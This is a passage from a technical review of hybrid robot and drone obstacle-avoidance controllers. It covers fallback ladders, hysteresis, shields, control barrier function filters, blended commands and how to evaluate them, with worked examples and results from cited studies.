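**Estimated value.** A controller could also estimate the return from the learned policy and from the rule module, and use whichever is higher. This accounts for speed as well as safety, but the estimate may be wrong in the rare cases the rule module is meant to cover. Suppose the learned policy scores 60 points in ordinary layouts and minus 100 when a thin post is in the way, which happens in one run in 500. If the estimating network cannot distinguish the two cases, it learns their average, 59.7 points. A rule module that scores 50 points in both would never take over. Sharma and colleagues considered earlier planners that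 use a neural network to learn when to switch, and chose fixed rules partly because a learned switch needs more training and may not work well in new surroundings.

### What the fallback does

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it gives the rest of the system time to work. But if the policy and sensor readings stay the same, the stopped robot will usually get the same bad command again, so it needs another way to continue.

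Backing up gives the robot room to turn, but the robot needs a way to check that the ground behind it is clear. Fan and colleagues did not let their robots reverse because the laser scanner covered only the 180 degrees in front. A robot without a rear sensor can retrace its last few seconds of movement, since that path was clear when the robot crossed it. A person may have stepped there since, so the robot should reverse slowly and only for a short distance.

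Wall following works well in dead ends, but it is less useful among people or other robots because the edge the robot is following may move.

Many navigation systems rerun the global planner every few seconds or after a "patience" timer runs out, according to Sharma and colleagues. Replanning can find a way round a new obstacle if it is on the map; otherwise, the planner will return the same blocked route.

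In Wang and colleagues' deadlock system, replanning decides which robot goes first. The system cuts out a small grid around the blocked robots and runs a planner called Push-and-Rotate, which moves robots aside or around a loop to let others pass. The planner gives each robot a short list of waypoints. The learned policy still steers these robots, at a slightly reduced speed, and robots outside the group carry on as before. If every connected part of the grid has at least two free cells, the planner finds a solution whenever one exists. The robots clear the deadlock only if the learned policy follows the waypoints, and the proof assumes that it does.

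Wang and colleagues tested this with groups of robots that had to swap sides through a doorway or a corridor 5 metres long, both 1.5 metres wide. A run succeeded only if every robot arrived without a collision. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Robots | Doorway, policy alone | Doorway, with planner | Corridor, policy alone | Corridor, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6 | 100 | 8.8 | 100 |
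| 6 | 48.0 | 98.4 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 39.3 | 95.5 | 0 | 100 |

Some of these percentages are impossible with the stated 100 runs per setting, so the number of runs is unclear. The gain is still far too large to be chance. However, the layouts were chosen to produce deadlocks, so robots in open rooms would benefit much less.

Calling a person covers situations the engineer did not foresee, but it is the slowest option. It also requires available staff, so a fleet of robots that calls often is expensive to run.

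### A four-step ladder

Zhong and colleagues arrange several of these fallbacks in a fixed order. The ladder starts when the rule-based check has rejected every candidate movement:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Reverse along the recorded path to the last place where at least one movement passed the check.
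3. Replan, with more candidates, more variety among them and a shorter look ahead.
4. Ask a person to drive by remote control, and save the sensor data for later analysis.

The robot is supposed to try the steps in order until one succeeds. But the sequence assumes that a safe stop is always available, so the robot would never reach step 2 if a completed stop counted as success. Engineers should define success as having a safe way to continue, and set a time limit for each step.

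Zhong and colleagues tested each version of the system in 600 simulated robot-arm runs. Adding the rule-based check and the ladder to the basic policy cut the share of runs with a collision from 18 to 4 per cent, but raised the share that got stuck from 12 to 17 per cent. When the learned predictor also ranked the movements that passed the check, 3 per cent of runs had a collision and 9 per cent got stuck. The robot then needed the ladder in 8 per cent of runs instead of 11, because it chose better among the safe movements. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder, but they give only the combined rate, so the value of each step is unknown.

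### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping first is reasonable when nothing is approaching. In Sharma and colleagues' pedestrian test, a person walked quickly towards the robot, which had to back up or move round them to avoid a collision. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second, detected 4 metres away, would reach the example robot in less than 2.7 seconds if it stopped at once. If it reversed at full speed, they would still reach it in 4 seconds. Moving half a metre sideways takes one second of driving, plus the time to turn. Most people would walk round the robot, but someone pushing a tall trolley might not notice it.

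Before stopping the robot, the rule module can check whether a collision would still occur. It repeats the collision prediction with the robot's speed set to zero, and if it still predicts a collision, it moves the robot out of the way.

Some places are also bad for stopping even when nothing is about to hit the robot. A robot that stops in a doorway can cause the kind of deadlock that Wang and colleagues set out to clear, and one that stops in front of a fire exit blocks people's way out. In such places, the fallback should take the robot to a known waiting place. A drone stops by hovering, which drains its battery and relies on a good position estimate. If that estimate has failed, the drone may drift into the obstacle it was trying to avoid.

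The stop also depends on the robot behaving as it did when the engineers checked it. Zhong and colleagues say their safety argument does not cover a heavier load, which changes the braking distance, or a transparent obstacle that the sensor misses.

### Returning control too early

A robot going round an obstacle has to steer away from it, pass it and then turn back to its route. Sharma and colleagues describe how DWA can fail at this even without a switch between controllers. As the robot steers away, the pull back towards the route grows, and the robot may turn back before it has passed the obstacle. It then has to steer away again with less room. The same thing happens if a rule module hands back control too early and the learned policy turns straight towards the target.

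Suppose the rule module is steering the example robot around the pillar, which is 1 metre across. The robot is 1 metre short of the pillar's centre and has moved 0.75 metres to the side, and the target is 3 metres beyond the pillar. A straight line from the robot's centre to the target misses the pillar by 5 centimetres, so the route passes a simple test for obstacles. But the robot's body extends 20 centimetres from its centre, so it would hit the pillar if it followed that line.

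A proper clearance test checks a strip as wide as the robot plus its margin on both sides, which is 1 metre here. This test would keep the rule module in control until the robot had moved further around the obstacle. But in an alcove 0.8 metres wide, a 1-metre strip is never clear, so the learned policy would never regain control. The test should therefore use the smaller margin whenever the rule module has limited the robot to a low speed.

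After a dead end, returning control to the learned policy should also require progress towards the target, as the rule for leaving a wall does. Xu and colleagues let the rules control the drone until it is more than 8 centimetres closer to the target than its previous closest point. Wang and colleagues' robots return to their original routes after finishing the temporary waypoints, by which time each has reached at least the next waypoint on its own route.

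Another risk is that the fallback leaves the robot in a position that was rare in the policy's training, such as stopped facing a wall.

### Rapid switching

If takeover and handback use the same threshold, control can pass back and forth many times a second. Suppose the rule module takes over when an obstacle is within 0.3 metres and hands control back as soon as the obstacle is further away. The module backs the robot away to 0.31 metres, the policy drives it forward to 0.26, and the module takes over again. Sensor noise can cause the same switching in a robot that is standing still. The laser scanner on Fan and colleagues' physical robots was accurate to within 3 centimetres at short range, so an obstacle at 0.30 metres could give readings from 0.27 to 0.33. Their switch does not prevent this repeated switching, because it uses the same radius in both directions and has no memory.

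An exit margin adds hysteresis, so the rule module might take over 0.3 metres from an obstacle but hand control back only at 0.5. If distance readings are off by up to 3 centimetres either way, any gap of more than 6 centimetres between the thresholds stops noise alone from switching control back and forth. The robot can still loop more slowly, with the module backing it away to 0.5 metres and the policy driving it straight back to 0.3.

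A minimum dwell time, the shortest period a controller must stay in charge, slows that loop. It should apply only to the rule module. If the learned policy had to keep control for at least 2 seconds, the example robot could travel a metre towards an obstacle before the module was allowed to take over. Wang and colleagues keep the same group of robots in the coordinated manoeuvre for a set number of steps and impose a waiting period between detections. That wait is acceptable for a deadlock, because the robots are barely moving, but it would be dangerous for a collision trigger.

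Requiring several readings before a switch also filters out noise, provided the requirement applies to switching away from the safer controller. Sharma and colleagues require three blocked checks before switching to the learned planner, but a single clear check returns control to DWA. One false clear reading in front of an obstacle therefore gives DWA control for three checks, or 0.6 seconds, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 30 centimetres. This caused no collisions in their tests. Requiring three clear checks before the return would remove the risk, but the robot would spend another 0.4 seconds under the slower planner each time.

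For the example robot, the rule module could reasonably take over immediately and hand control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.5 metres away and the strip towards the next waypoint has been clear for a full second. The module should also count its takeovers. If it has taken over three times and the robot is no closer to its target, handing control back again will probably get the robot stuck in the same way, so the module should keep control and replan or call a person.

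## Correcting the learned action instead of replacing it

In some hybrid controllers, the learned policy and the rule module both act at every step. The policy proposes a command, the rules correct it, and the robot carries out the result. The controller therefore doesn't have to decide when the rules should take over or when to hand control back. Fan (2026), in *Energy-efficient UAV−UGV coordinated control under line-of-sight maintenance constraint*, describes a drone controlled this way that scouts ahead of a ground vehicle. A policy trained with SAC proposes a velocity, and a safety filter adjusts it to avoid obstacles and keep the ground vehicle in view.

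### Shields

A shield removes forbidden actions from a discrete set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing the shield either before the policy, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Suppose the example robot faces a pillar, and its policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.70, "left" 0.15, "right" 0.10 and "stop" 0.05. The shield forbids "forward". *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives a formula that sets the forbidden action's probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, here 0.30. "Left" rises to 0.50, "right" to 0.33 and "stop" to 0.17. If the shield forbids every action, a default policy acts instead.

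The shield also needs a test for what is unsafe. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a complete model of a small grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and compares each risk with a threshold. On a slippery floor beside lava, the choice of threshold, such as 1 or 0.1 per cent, determines how far the agent must stay from the edge. A robot in a real room has no finite list of states, so an engineer would first have to divide the floor, headings and speeds into cells.

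A shield can leave the robot stuck. If the shield forbids "forward", the robot might turn 10 degrees left. The pillar still blocks it, and a policy without memory may now prefer "right" because the target is on that side. The robot then turns back and forth until time runs out. A shield that is too strict also discards good actions. For example, a fixed margin of 0.3 metres would forbid every step into the 0.8-metre alcove.

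### Control barrier functions

For continuous commands, a safety filter can use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. The function h gives every position a number that is positive where the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative inside the obstacle. For a robot that commands its own velocity u, the barrier condition is:

∇h · u + αh ≥ 0

The term ∇h · u is the rate at which h changes when the robot moves with velocity u. The gain α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the obstacle, h is large, so it can fall quickly, but at the boundary h is zero, so it cannot fall at all.

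Take a drone that flies due east towards the centre of a round pillar. The pillar's radius of 0.5 metres, the drone's 0.2 and a margin of 0.3 add up to a disc of radius 1 metre that the drone's centre must not enter. With the disc at the origin and the drone at distance r from it, let h = r² − 1 and α = 1. If the drone approaches at speed v, h falls at a rate of 2rv, so the condition becomes:

v ≤ (r² − 1) / 2r

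The policy commands 1 metre per second, twice the drone's usual speed, to keep the numbers simple.

| Distance from centre (m) | h | Highest allowed approach speed (m/s) | Speed after filtering (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.25 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter as a short formula, which the robot can compute without a search. If a command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it adds the smallest velocity that makes the condition hold, which in this example points straight away from the disc. At 2 metres it adds 0.25 metres per second westwards. If the policy instead commands the same speed towards the north-east, the robot approaches the disc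 at only 0.71 metres per second, so the filter leaves the command unchanged.

Once the filter is active, h shrinks by the same proportion every second. A drone that starts 2 metres from the disc's centre is 45 centimetres from its edge after one second, 7 centimetres after three seconds and 1 centimetre after five, but never reaches the edge.

A higher gain lets the drone fly at full speed for longer. With a gain of 2, the filter first acts at 1.6 metres instead of 2.4. But the controller updates only ten times a second, so with a gain above 10 the drone could cross the boundary before the next update. Braking ability limits the gain further. Even with a gain of 1, slowing from 1 metre per second requires a deceleration of 0.59 metres per second squared, but the example robot can manage only 0.5. From the robot's top speed of half a metre per second, it needs only 0.35.

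### Safe but stuck

The drone in this example avoids the obstacle but never gets past it. The barrier condition covers only collisions, so it doesn't ensure that the drone completes its task.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where such a filter stalls a robot whose controller would otherwise always reach the target. For the drone, the stall points are the places on the boundary where the policy's command points straight into the obstacle. Changing the gain does not move them. On a flat floor, a single bounded obstacle always has at least one stall point, for much the same topological reason that a continuous policy must fail from some starting point.

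The drone stalls forever only if it heads exactly for the disc's centre. Suppose it starts 2 metres west of the centre and 1 centimetre north of the east-west line through it, and the policy still commands due east. The filter removes most of the motion towards the disc but leaves the small part that runs along its edge. As the drone slides north, the edge turns away from it and this part grows, roughly in proportion to the offset. The drone draws level with the centre after about 6.8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds without the obstacle. It takes 4.5 seconds from an offset of 10 centimetres and 9.1 seconds from 1 millimetre. Each tenfold reduction in the offset adds 2.3 seconds, so a very small offset can still use up much of the time limit.

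Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result in *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* for a class of vehicles that cannot move freely in every direction. With one elliptical obstacle, there is exactly one stall point, and the vehicle reaches the target from every starting point that is not on a particular curve.

The offset helps only if the policy does not correct it. Suppose the policy steers back to its original line at a sideways speed of 2 metres per second for every metre of offset. This correction is stronger than the slide along the edge, so it pulls the drone back to the stall point, and any drone that reaches the edge within 60 degrees of the head-on point gets stuck. A policy trained to follow a route closely could therefore stall far more often than one that only heads in the right direction. Reis, Aguiar and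 Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that controllers based on barrier functions can create such traps even with a single convex obstacle.

Tuning the policy and the filter together can remove the traps. Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for simple linear controllers by simulating many runs and adjusting both parts to bring the robot closer to its target. In a scene with five elliptical obstacles, the untuned controller had three stall points that attracted the robot from the area around them. After tuning, the remaining stall points were all unstable, and the robot reached the target from every starting point they sampled.

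*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists other remedies, including a network that predicts how long the robot will be stuck and adjusts the gain as the robot drives. Changing the gain would not help in the head-on example, because the stall point would not move. A progress trigger is a simpler remedy. When the filter has held the robot almost still for a second, the rule module adds a sideways command and keeps the command in that direction until the robot has passed the obstacle.

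### When no command is safe

Sometimes no command meets the barrier condition. Suppose the disc surrounds a trolley that someone pushes towards the drone at 1.5 metres per second. Even if the drone retreats at 1 metre per second, the gap closes at 0.5 metres per second, which violates the condition once the drone is within 1.6 metres of the disc's centre.

The command that breaks the condition least is not always the safest. Here that command is a straight retreat, and the trolley hits the drone after about 1.8 seconds. If the drone moves sideways instead, it passes 0.89 metres from the trolley's centre, inside the margin but clear of the 0.7 metres at which the two would touch. The condition does not capture this difference because it measures only how h is changing at that instant.

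*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with a filter that predicts further ahead. One network learns to predict the worst safety violation that will follow an action, and another learns to change the policy's command as little as possible while keeping that violation within bounds. If no action can keep it within bounds, the filter shifts the command towards the action with the smallest predicted violation. When a 29-joint humanoid robot using the filter was pushed hard, it gave up its balance and fell away from a protected area representing a person. Because the filter is itself learned, it does not offer the guarantee of a hand-written condition.

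### Blended and added commands

Other designs combine a learned command and a rule-based one by arithmetic. Blending takes a weighted average:

command = (1 − λ) · rule command + λ · learned command

Residual control keeps the rule command at full strength, instead of reducing it with a weight λ between 0 and 1, and adds a learned correction to it. *Learning Vision-based Reactive Policies for Obstacle Avoidance* (Aljalbout, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to a robot arm. A hand-written controller pulls the gripper towards its goal like a damped spring, and a network adds a correction based on camera images of the obstacles. The network learned to avoid a single obstacle in less than an hour of practice because it did not have to learn how to reach the goal.

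Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* that in residual control, the rule-based controller may treat the learned correction as a disturbance and work against it. Their algorithm, CHEQ, instead blends the actions of the controller and the learned policy, adjusting the policy's weight at every step. Several critic networks estimate the value of the policy's proposed action, and the more their estimates differ, the less weight the policy gets. For example, the weight might be 1 when the spread of the estimates is below 1 point, 0.6 at 2 points, and 0.2 above 3 points.

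Cramer and colleagues tested CHEQ on a simulated racing car, with a rule-based controller that followed the centre line. After training on one track, ten copies of each learned controller drove on ten new tracks. Two versions of CHEQ stayed on the track in 97 and 95 per cent of runs. The rule-based controller alone stayed on in every run but drove more slowly. Training with a fixed weight of 0.5 was safer than training with plain SAC but produced a slower car.

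In the few runs that failed, CHEQ detected high uncertainty and shifted the weight to the rule-based controller, which could not recover the car. The car was probably already going too fast by then, since the rule-based controller was reliable when it drove slowly from the start. The critics' disagreement is also a poor warning when they all make the same error, as they might in front of a glass door. The test also did not include the situation in which blending is most dangerous, because a racing track has no pillar in the middle.

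### Why the average of two safe commands can be unsafe

Suppose the example drone is 1 metre from the centre of the pillar. The policy steers 45 degrees to the left and the rule module 45 degrees to the right, both at 0.5 metres per second. Either command, if the drone keeps to it, just clears the pillar, but their average sends the drone straight at it at 0.35 metres per second. To clear the pillar, the drone must head at least 44.4 degrees away from the line to the centre, so a weighted average still causes a collision if the policy's weight is between about 1 and 99 per cent.

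The result falls in the gap between two groups of safe headings, as it does when a network averages left and right demonstrations. Mathematicians call a set with such a gap nonconvex. The problem is well known in shared control, where a computer helps a person to steer. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes it. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reproduced it in simulation, where a nearly ideal operator and a robot each gave collision-free commands towards opposite sides of an obstacle, but blending the two commands caused a collision. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods.

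A barrier filter applied after the blend prevents the collision. The velocities that meet the barrier condition at a given position form a convex set, so the average of any two also meets it. But the blended command still points at the middle of the pillar, so the drone stalls in front of it. To get past, the controller should blend the two commands only when both lead around the same side, and otherwise choose one and keep to it.

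### A potential field as a training guide

Rules can also shape the policy's reward instead of its commands. Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, trained a seven-jointed robot arm with PPO to reach a target among ten spheres. The policy received the distance to the nearest obstacle and the direction away from it, measured either at the hand alone or at the hand and four other points on the arm. In some versions, the reward was also higher for movements in the direction given by an artificial potential field. After training, the network alone controlled the arm.

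The table gives the share of runs that reached the target without a collision, out of 100 simulated runs and 10 on a physical arm with two obstacles.

| Where the policy measured distance | Potential field in the reward | Simulation (%) | Physical arm (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand only | No | 62 | 60 | 1.8 |
| Hand only | Yes | 75 | 40 | 4.1 |
| Hand and arm | No | 56 | 70 | 2.5 |
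| Hand and arm | Yes | 78 | 70 | 4.4 |

In simulation, the guidance raised success by 13 and 22 percentage points, though training took about twice as long. The guidance brought no visible gain on the physical arm, but ten runs are too few to rule one out. Ikeshima and colleagues attribute some of the physical collisions to the single camera, which could not see behind the obstacles. A policy that received the obstacles' coordinates and no guidance succeeded in only 35 per cent of simulated runs, so the form of the distance information may matter as much as the guidance.

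The potential field included a sideways push to help the arm escape local minima. The direction of this push comes from the cross product of the arm's motion and the direction away from the obstacle. When the arm moves exactly straight at the obstacle, the product is zero and the sideways direction is undefined, but the slightest deviation restores the push at full strength.

### Policies trained without the filter

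A policy trained without a filter may work badly when one is added. Suppose the policy learned to pass the pillar with 5 centimetres to spare, but the filter keeps the robot 30 centimetres away. The policy steers the robot toward the pillar, the filter steers it away, and the policy steers it back again. Engineers call this rapid back-and-forth "chattering".

Cramer and colleagues use a pole balanced on a cart as a simple example. A deliberately bad rule-based controller always pushes left, and its commands are blended with the learned policy's at equal weight. If the policy learns from the blended commands, it correctly learns that an upright pole needs no force. It therefore commands zero, but the other controller still pushes left and the pole falls. If the algorithm instead records the policy's own commands and their results, the policy learns to push right and cancel the bias. When the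 weight changes over time, the policy also needs the weight as an input.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the mismatch on a drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They made the permitted area slightly smaller than the figure, so the filter had to intervene. In simulation, a PPO policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 out of 250 by itself and 200.2 once they added the filter. A policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 and changed its commands less than half as sharply. On a physical drone with the filter on, the policy trained without it scored 263.5 out of 375 and the policy trained with it scored 316.1.

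During training with the filter, the filter corrected every command, larger corrections reduced the reward more, and every episode began in a state from which the drone could stay safe. Much of the gain was possible without these three measures. A policy that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without the filter, but penalised for leaving the permitted area, scored 311.7 on the physical drone. Policies trained with the filter may come to depend on it, and some failed almost completely without it.

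The mismatch can hurt performance more when the robot faces an opponent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to race past each other to a line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. In the version where both robots attack, adding a learned safety filter after training raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of their games, while the best of the others won 56 per cent. In the version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter to one policy cut its win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent without making it safer.

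*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce performance in the long run. If the same filter corrects the policy during and after training, the best policy for the filtered robot scores as well as the best policy that is always safe. The proof requires a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure and allows all others. The barrier filter in the drone example is not perfect. It slows the drone from 2.4 metres away, although a drone that could change its velocity instantly could safely fly at full speed almost to the boundary.

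Learned filters can come close in practice. In one simulated walking task, the humanoid that Zhang and colleagues trained with their filter stayed safe in 99.95 per cent of runs and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. Training with the filter also favours policies that go round the pillar, because a policy that stalls there receives no reward while it waits.

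## Success rates with and without the rule module, and the time it costs

To find out whether the rules and the learned policy each help, an engineer has to compare the combined controller with the policy alone and with the rules alone. In Xu and colleagues' drone tests, for example, the rules alone reached as large a share of targets as the three combined controllers did on average.

All three controllers should be tested on the same layouts. If a tenth of random layouts are hard, one batch of 200 may easily contain 15 hard ones and another batch 25. A controller that fails on every hard layout and succeeds on the rest would score 92.5 per cent on the first batch and 87.5 per cent on the second.

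In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Path Planner for Self-Driving Wheelchairs*, Chen, Lee and colleagues compared a SAC policy, a rule-based planner and a hybrid of the two in simulation. They ran each controller ten times in each of eight scenarios, which included crowds and sudden obstacles. The hybrid completed all 80 runs without contact, while the other two each failed some runs. The team has not yet repeated the tests on a physical wheelchair.

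The controllers should also receive the same information, or the test report should state the difference. Hao compared the robot-arm policies, which had no information about the pillars, with a potential field that was given the pillars' positions and sizes. The potential field never collided and reached 90 per cent of its targets at every pillar size. The policies trained with a safety margin safely reached 94.3 per cent with pillars up to 45 millimetres in radius. Hao did not claim that the learned policies were better, because 4.3 points is only about two of the 50 targets.

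### A drone on a street of parked cars

Hatch, Mern and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Obstacle Avoidance Using a Monocular Camera*, ran all three tests on a simulated drone with a single forward-facing camera. The drone had to fly 100 metres along a street at about half the height of a car. Six cars stood along the street at 15-metre intervals, and the simulator moved each one to a random position across the street's width before every run.

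Ten times a second, a network converted the camera image into a coarse grid of 144 distances. A DQN policy then chose one of four commands: go straight at 3 metres per second, turn 15 degrees left or right at the same speed, or reverse slowly. A fallback took over if another network estimated the probability of a collision within the next second at more than 50 per cent.

Hatch and colleagues tried two fallbacks, both of which began by stopping the drone. The simpler one then took a new picture, flew the drone to within half a metre of one edge of the street and handed control back. The other built a map from the estimated distances and used A* to search for a path past the obstacle. If it found none, it turned the drone 30 degrees to each side and searched again, then backed up a metre and repeated the search.

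In the rules-only test, the drone flew straight ahead until the alarm went off, carried out the simple fallback and then flew straight ahead again. This controller still used learned networks to estimate distances and predict collisions, but no learned policy steered the drone. Each controller flew 1,000 runs.

| Controller | Completed (%) | Collisions outside the fallback (%) | Collisions during the fallback (%) | All collisions (%) | Steps per completed run |
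|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 81.9 | 17.2 | – | 17.2 | 333 |
| Rules alone | 39.2 | 24.5 | 36.1 | 60.6 | 617 |
| Policy with simple fallback | 94.9 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 440 |
| Policy with A* fallback | 84.2 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 15.6 | 468 |

The simple fallback prevented about seven in ten collisions, counting those that happened during the fallback itself. The paper lists these separately and leaves them out of its "collision rate", which was 1.8 per cent with the fallback and 17.2 per cent without it. Comparing only those two rates would give a reduction of nine in ten.

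The A* fallback raised completion by only 2.3 points, which could be chance even with 1,000 runs per controller. Hatch and colleagues found that A* often planned paths too close to the cars, probably because the estimated distances were inaccurate. The simple fallback hardly depended on those distances, but it did depend on the location of the street's edges, so it would need changes to work in a room.

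The rules-only result is a weak baseline. Without the policy, the controller flew straight at every car in its way, which probably triggered the fallback far more often, and each use carried some risk of a crash. A rule-based planner with an accurate map might have completed many more runs.

The policy alone flew at essentially full speed, since 100 metres at 3 metres per second takes 333 steps. With the rule module added, the flight took 440 steps, which is 11 seconds, or about a third, longer, so the average speed was about 2.3 metres per second. A policy limited to that speed might also have crashed less often, but Hatch and colleagues did not test one.

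Before adding the fallback, the researchers tried to reduce collisions by raising the crash penalty, which also applied to leaving the street. The reward was one point per metre of progress, and they kept training the same network with larger and larger penalties.

| Penalty (points) | Completed (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79.9 | 17.7 |
| 30 | 81.1 | 18.0 |
| 40 | 59.7 | 18.5 |

None of the increases reduced collisions. With a penalty of 40, the drone left the street in 17.7 per cent of runs and ran out of time in another 4 per cent. According to the paper, the combined controller used the network trained with this penalty. However, the policy alone scored 81.9 per cent in the final comparison, which is much closer to the result for the network trained with a penalty of 30.

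Better distance estimates did not solve the problem either. Hatch and colleagues trained another policy with exact distances from the simulator. The drone collided in only 9.4 per cent of runs but left the street in 24.5 per cent. Leaving the street early may explain some of the drop in collisions, because the drone then encounters fewer cars.

Most of the remaining danger came from the fallback and from returning control to the policy. In the version with the simple fallback, the policy's collisions with cars nearly always happened immediately after it regained control. The fallback had flown the drone most of the way around the car, and the policy then clipped the corner. Missed alarms caused almost no crashes.

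*DUGM-R* (2026) describes two measures against bad handbacks, where a learned fallback policy returns control to the main policy. During training, the fallback loses reward when a handback fails. In use, the switch applies hysteresis to the estimated risk.

### Why over half of the alarms were false

In the collision predictor's own test, 97.6 per cent of its alarms were correct, but a quarter of the frames in that test were dangerous, meaning that a collision followed within a second. In ordinary flight under the policy, only about 0.65 per cent of frames were dangerous.

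The predictor raised an alarm on about 95 per cent of dangerous frames, a figure known as its recall. It also raised one on about 0.8 per cent of safe frames, its false positive rate. Out of 10,000 frames of ordinary flight, 65 are dangerous and 9,935 are safe, so the expected numbers are:

Correct alarms: 0.95 × 65 ≈ 62

False alarms: 0.008 × 9,935 ≈ 79

False share: 79 / (62 + 79) ≈ 56 per cent

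Improving the policy increases the share of alarms that are false. If dangerous frames became ten times rarer and the predictor stayed the same, the predictor would raise about 6 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 93 per cent of alarms would be false.

These figures count frames, not takeovers. A run under the policy alone lasted about 295 frames, which gives two or three false alarms per run. Several false alarms in a row would cause only one takeover. Some "false" alarms may also have been useful, because a frame counts as safe even if the crash is 1.2 seconds away or the drone narrowly misses a car.

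Likewise, missing 5 per cent of dangerous frames does not mean missing 5 per cent of crashes, because the predictor can raise an alarm on any of the ten frames before each crash, although the last few are too late. At 3 metres per second, the drone is about 3 metres from the car on the first frame and 30 centimetres away on the last.

After a false alarm, this drone stops completely, flies to the edge of the street, and then returns control to the learned policy, which may itself lead to a crash. A false alarm would be much less disruptive if the fallback only slowed the drone until the next few frames confirmed the danger.

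### Why times over completed runs mislead

Hatch and colleagues averaged the number of steps over completed runs only, which is common practice. This can make a controller look slower just because it completes more of the difficult runs.

Suppose the example robot drives through ten layouts, eight easy and two hard. The policy alone finishes each easy layout in 12 seconds and crashes in both hard ones, so its average finishing time is 12 seconds. The hybrid controller also finishes each easy layout in 12 seconds, and it finishes each hard one in 30 seconds. Its average is 15.6 seconds, 30 per cent higher, even though it is no slower on the layouts that both controllers finish.

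*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped* (2026) warns that average path lengths are also misleadingly short for methods with low success rates, because the averages leave out failed runs.

One remedy is to compare times only on layouts that both controllers completed, as Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) did for their planners in *PA-SaR*, a study of simulated rescue robots. In the ten-layout example, both controllers would then average 12 seconds. But this comparison leaves out the hard layouts, where the rule module helps, so the success rates have to appear beside the times.

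Another remedy is to count each failed run as if it had lasted until the time limit, as *OSCAR* (2026) does. With a limit of 60 seconds, the policy in the example averages 21.6 seconds and the hybrid 15.6, so the order reverses. But the averages then depend on the limit, and with *OSCAR*'s one-hour limit the policy would average more than 12 minutes. This method also counts a crash the same as a harmless timeout.

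This effect alone can't explain the difference between 333 and 440 steps in the drone study. If the fallback added no time to the runs that the policy could complete alone, the other 13 per cent of runs would need to average about 1,117 steps to produce an overall average of 440. That is almost twice the average for the rules alone, so the fallback must also have slowed many runs that would have succeeded without it.

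### A potential field blended with three policies

*A New Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Artificial Potential Field Method* (Jin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger effect on times. A simulated drone started in the centre of a square area and had to reach a randomly placed target. The policy received the distance and direction to the target, so the task is close to ordinary navigation, although Jin and colleagues call it a search.

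Their controller blends two commands at every step, without waiting for a trigger. One comes from the learned policy and the other from a potential field that pushes the drone away from obstacles but doesn't pull it towards the target. The policy has a weight of 0.7 for forward speed but only 0.3 for turning rate, so the potential field has more influence on turning. For example, if the policy commands a left turn at 10 degrees per second and the field commands a right turn at 10, the drone turns right at 4.

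Jin and colleagues tested PPO, SAC and TD3, which is similar to SAC but trains a deterministic policy. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful runs.

| Algorithm | No obstacles, policy alone | Obstacles, policy alone | Obstacles, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 87%, 265 steps | 10.7%, 125 steps | 59.8%, 340 steps |
| TD3 | 97%, 160 steps | 8.4%, 102 steps | 16.4%, 475 steps |
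| SAC | 99%, 159 steps | 28.2%, 111 steps | 73.6%, 153 steps |

With SAC, the potential field raised the success rate by 45 percentage points and the average number of steps by 38 per cent, from 111 to 153. But without the field, all three policies apparently reached the target faster among obstacles than in an empty area. Obstacles cannot shorten a route, so the drone probably succeeded only when the target was nearby, which would mean the averages with obstacles cover mostly short trips.

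The blended SAC controller needed about as many steps among obstacles as SAC alone needed in the empty area. Much of the 42 extra steps may therefore come from completing longer trips. The same cannot be true of PPO and TD3, because their blended versions took far longer than the policies alone did in the empty area. Blended TD3 took three times as long and still failed in five of six runs.

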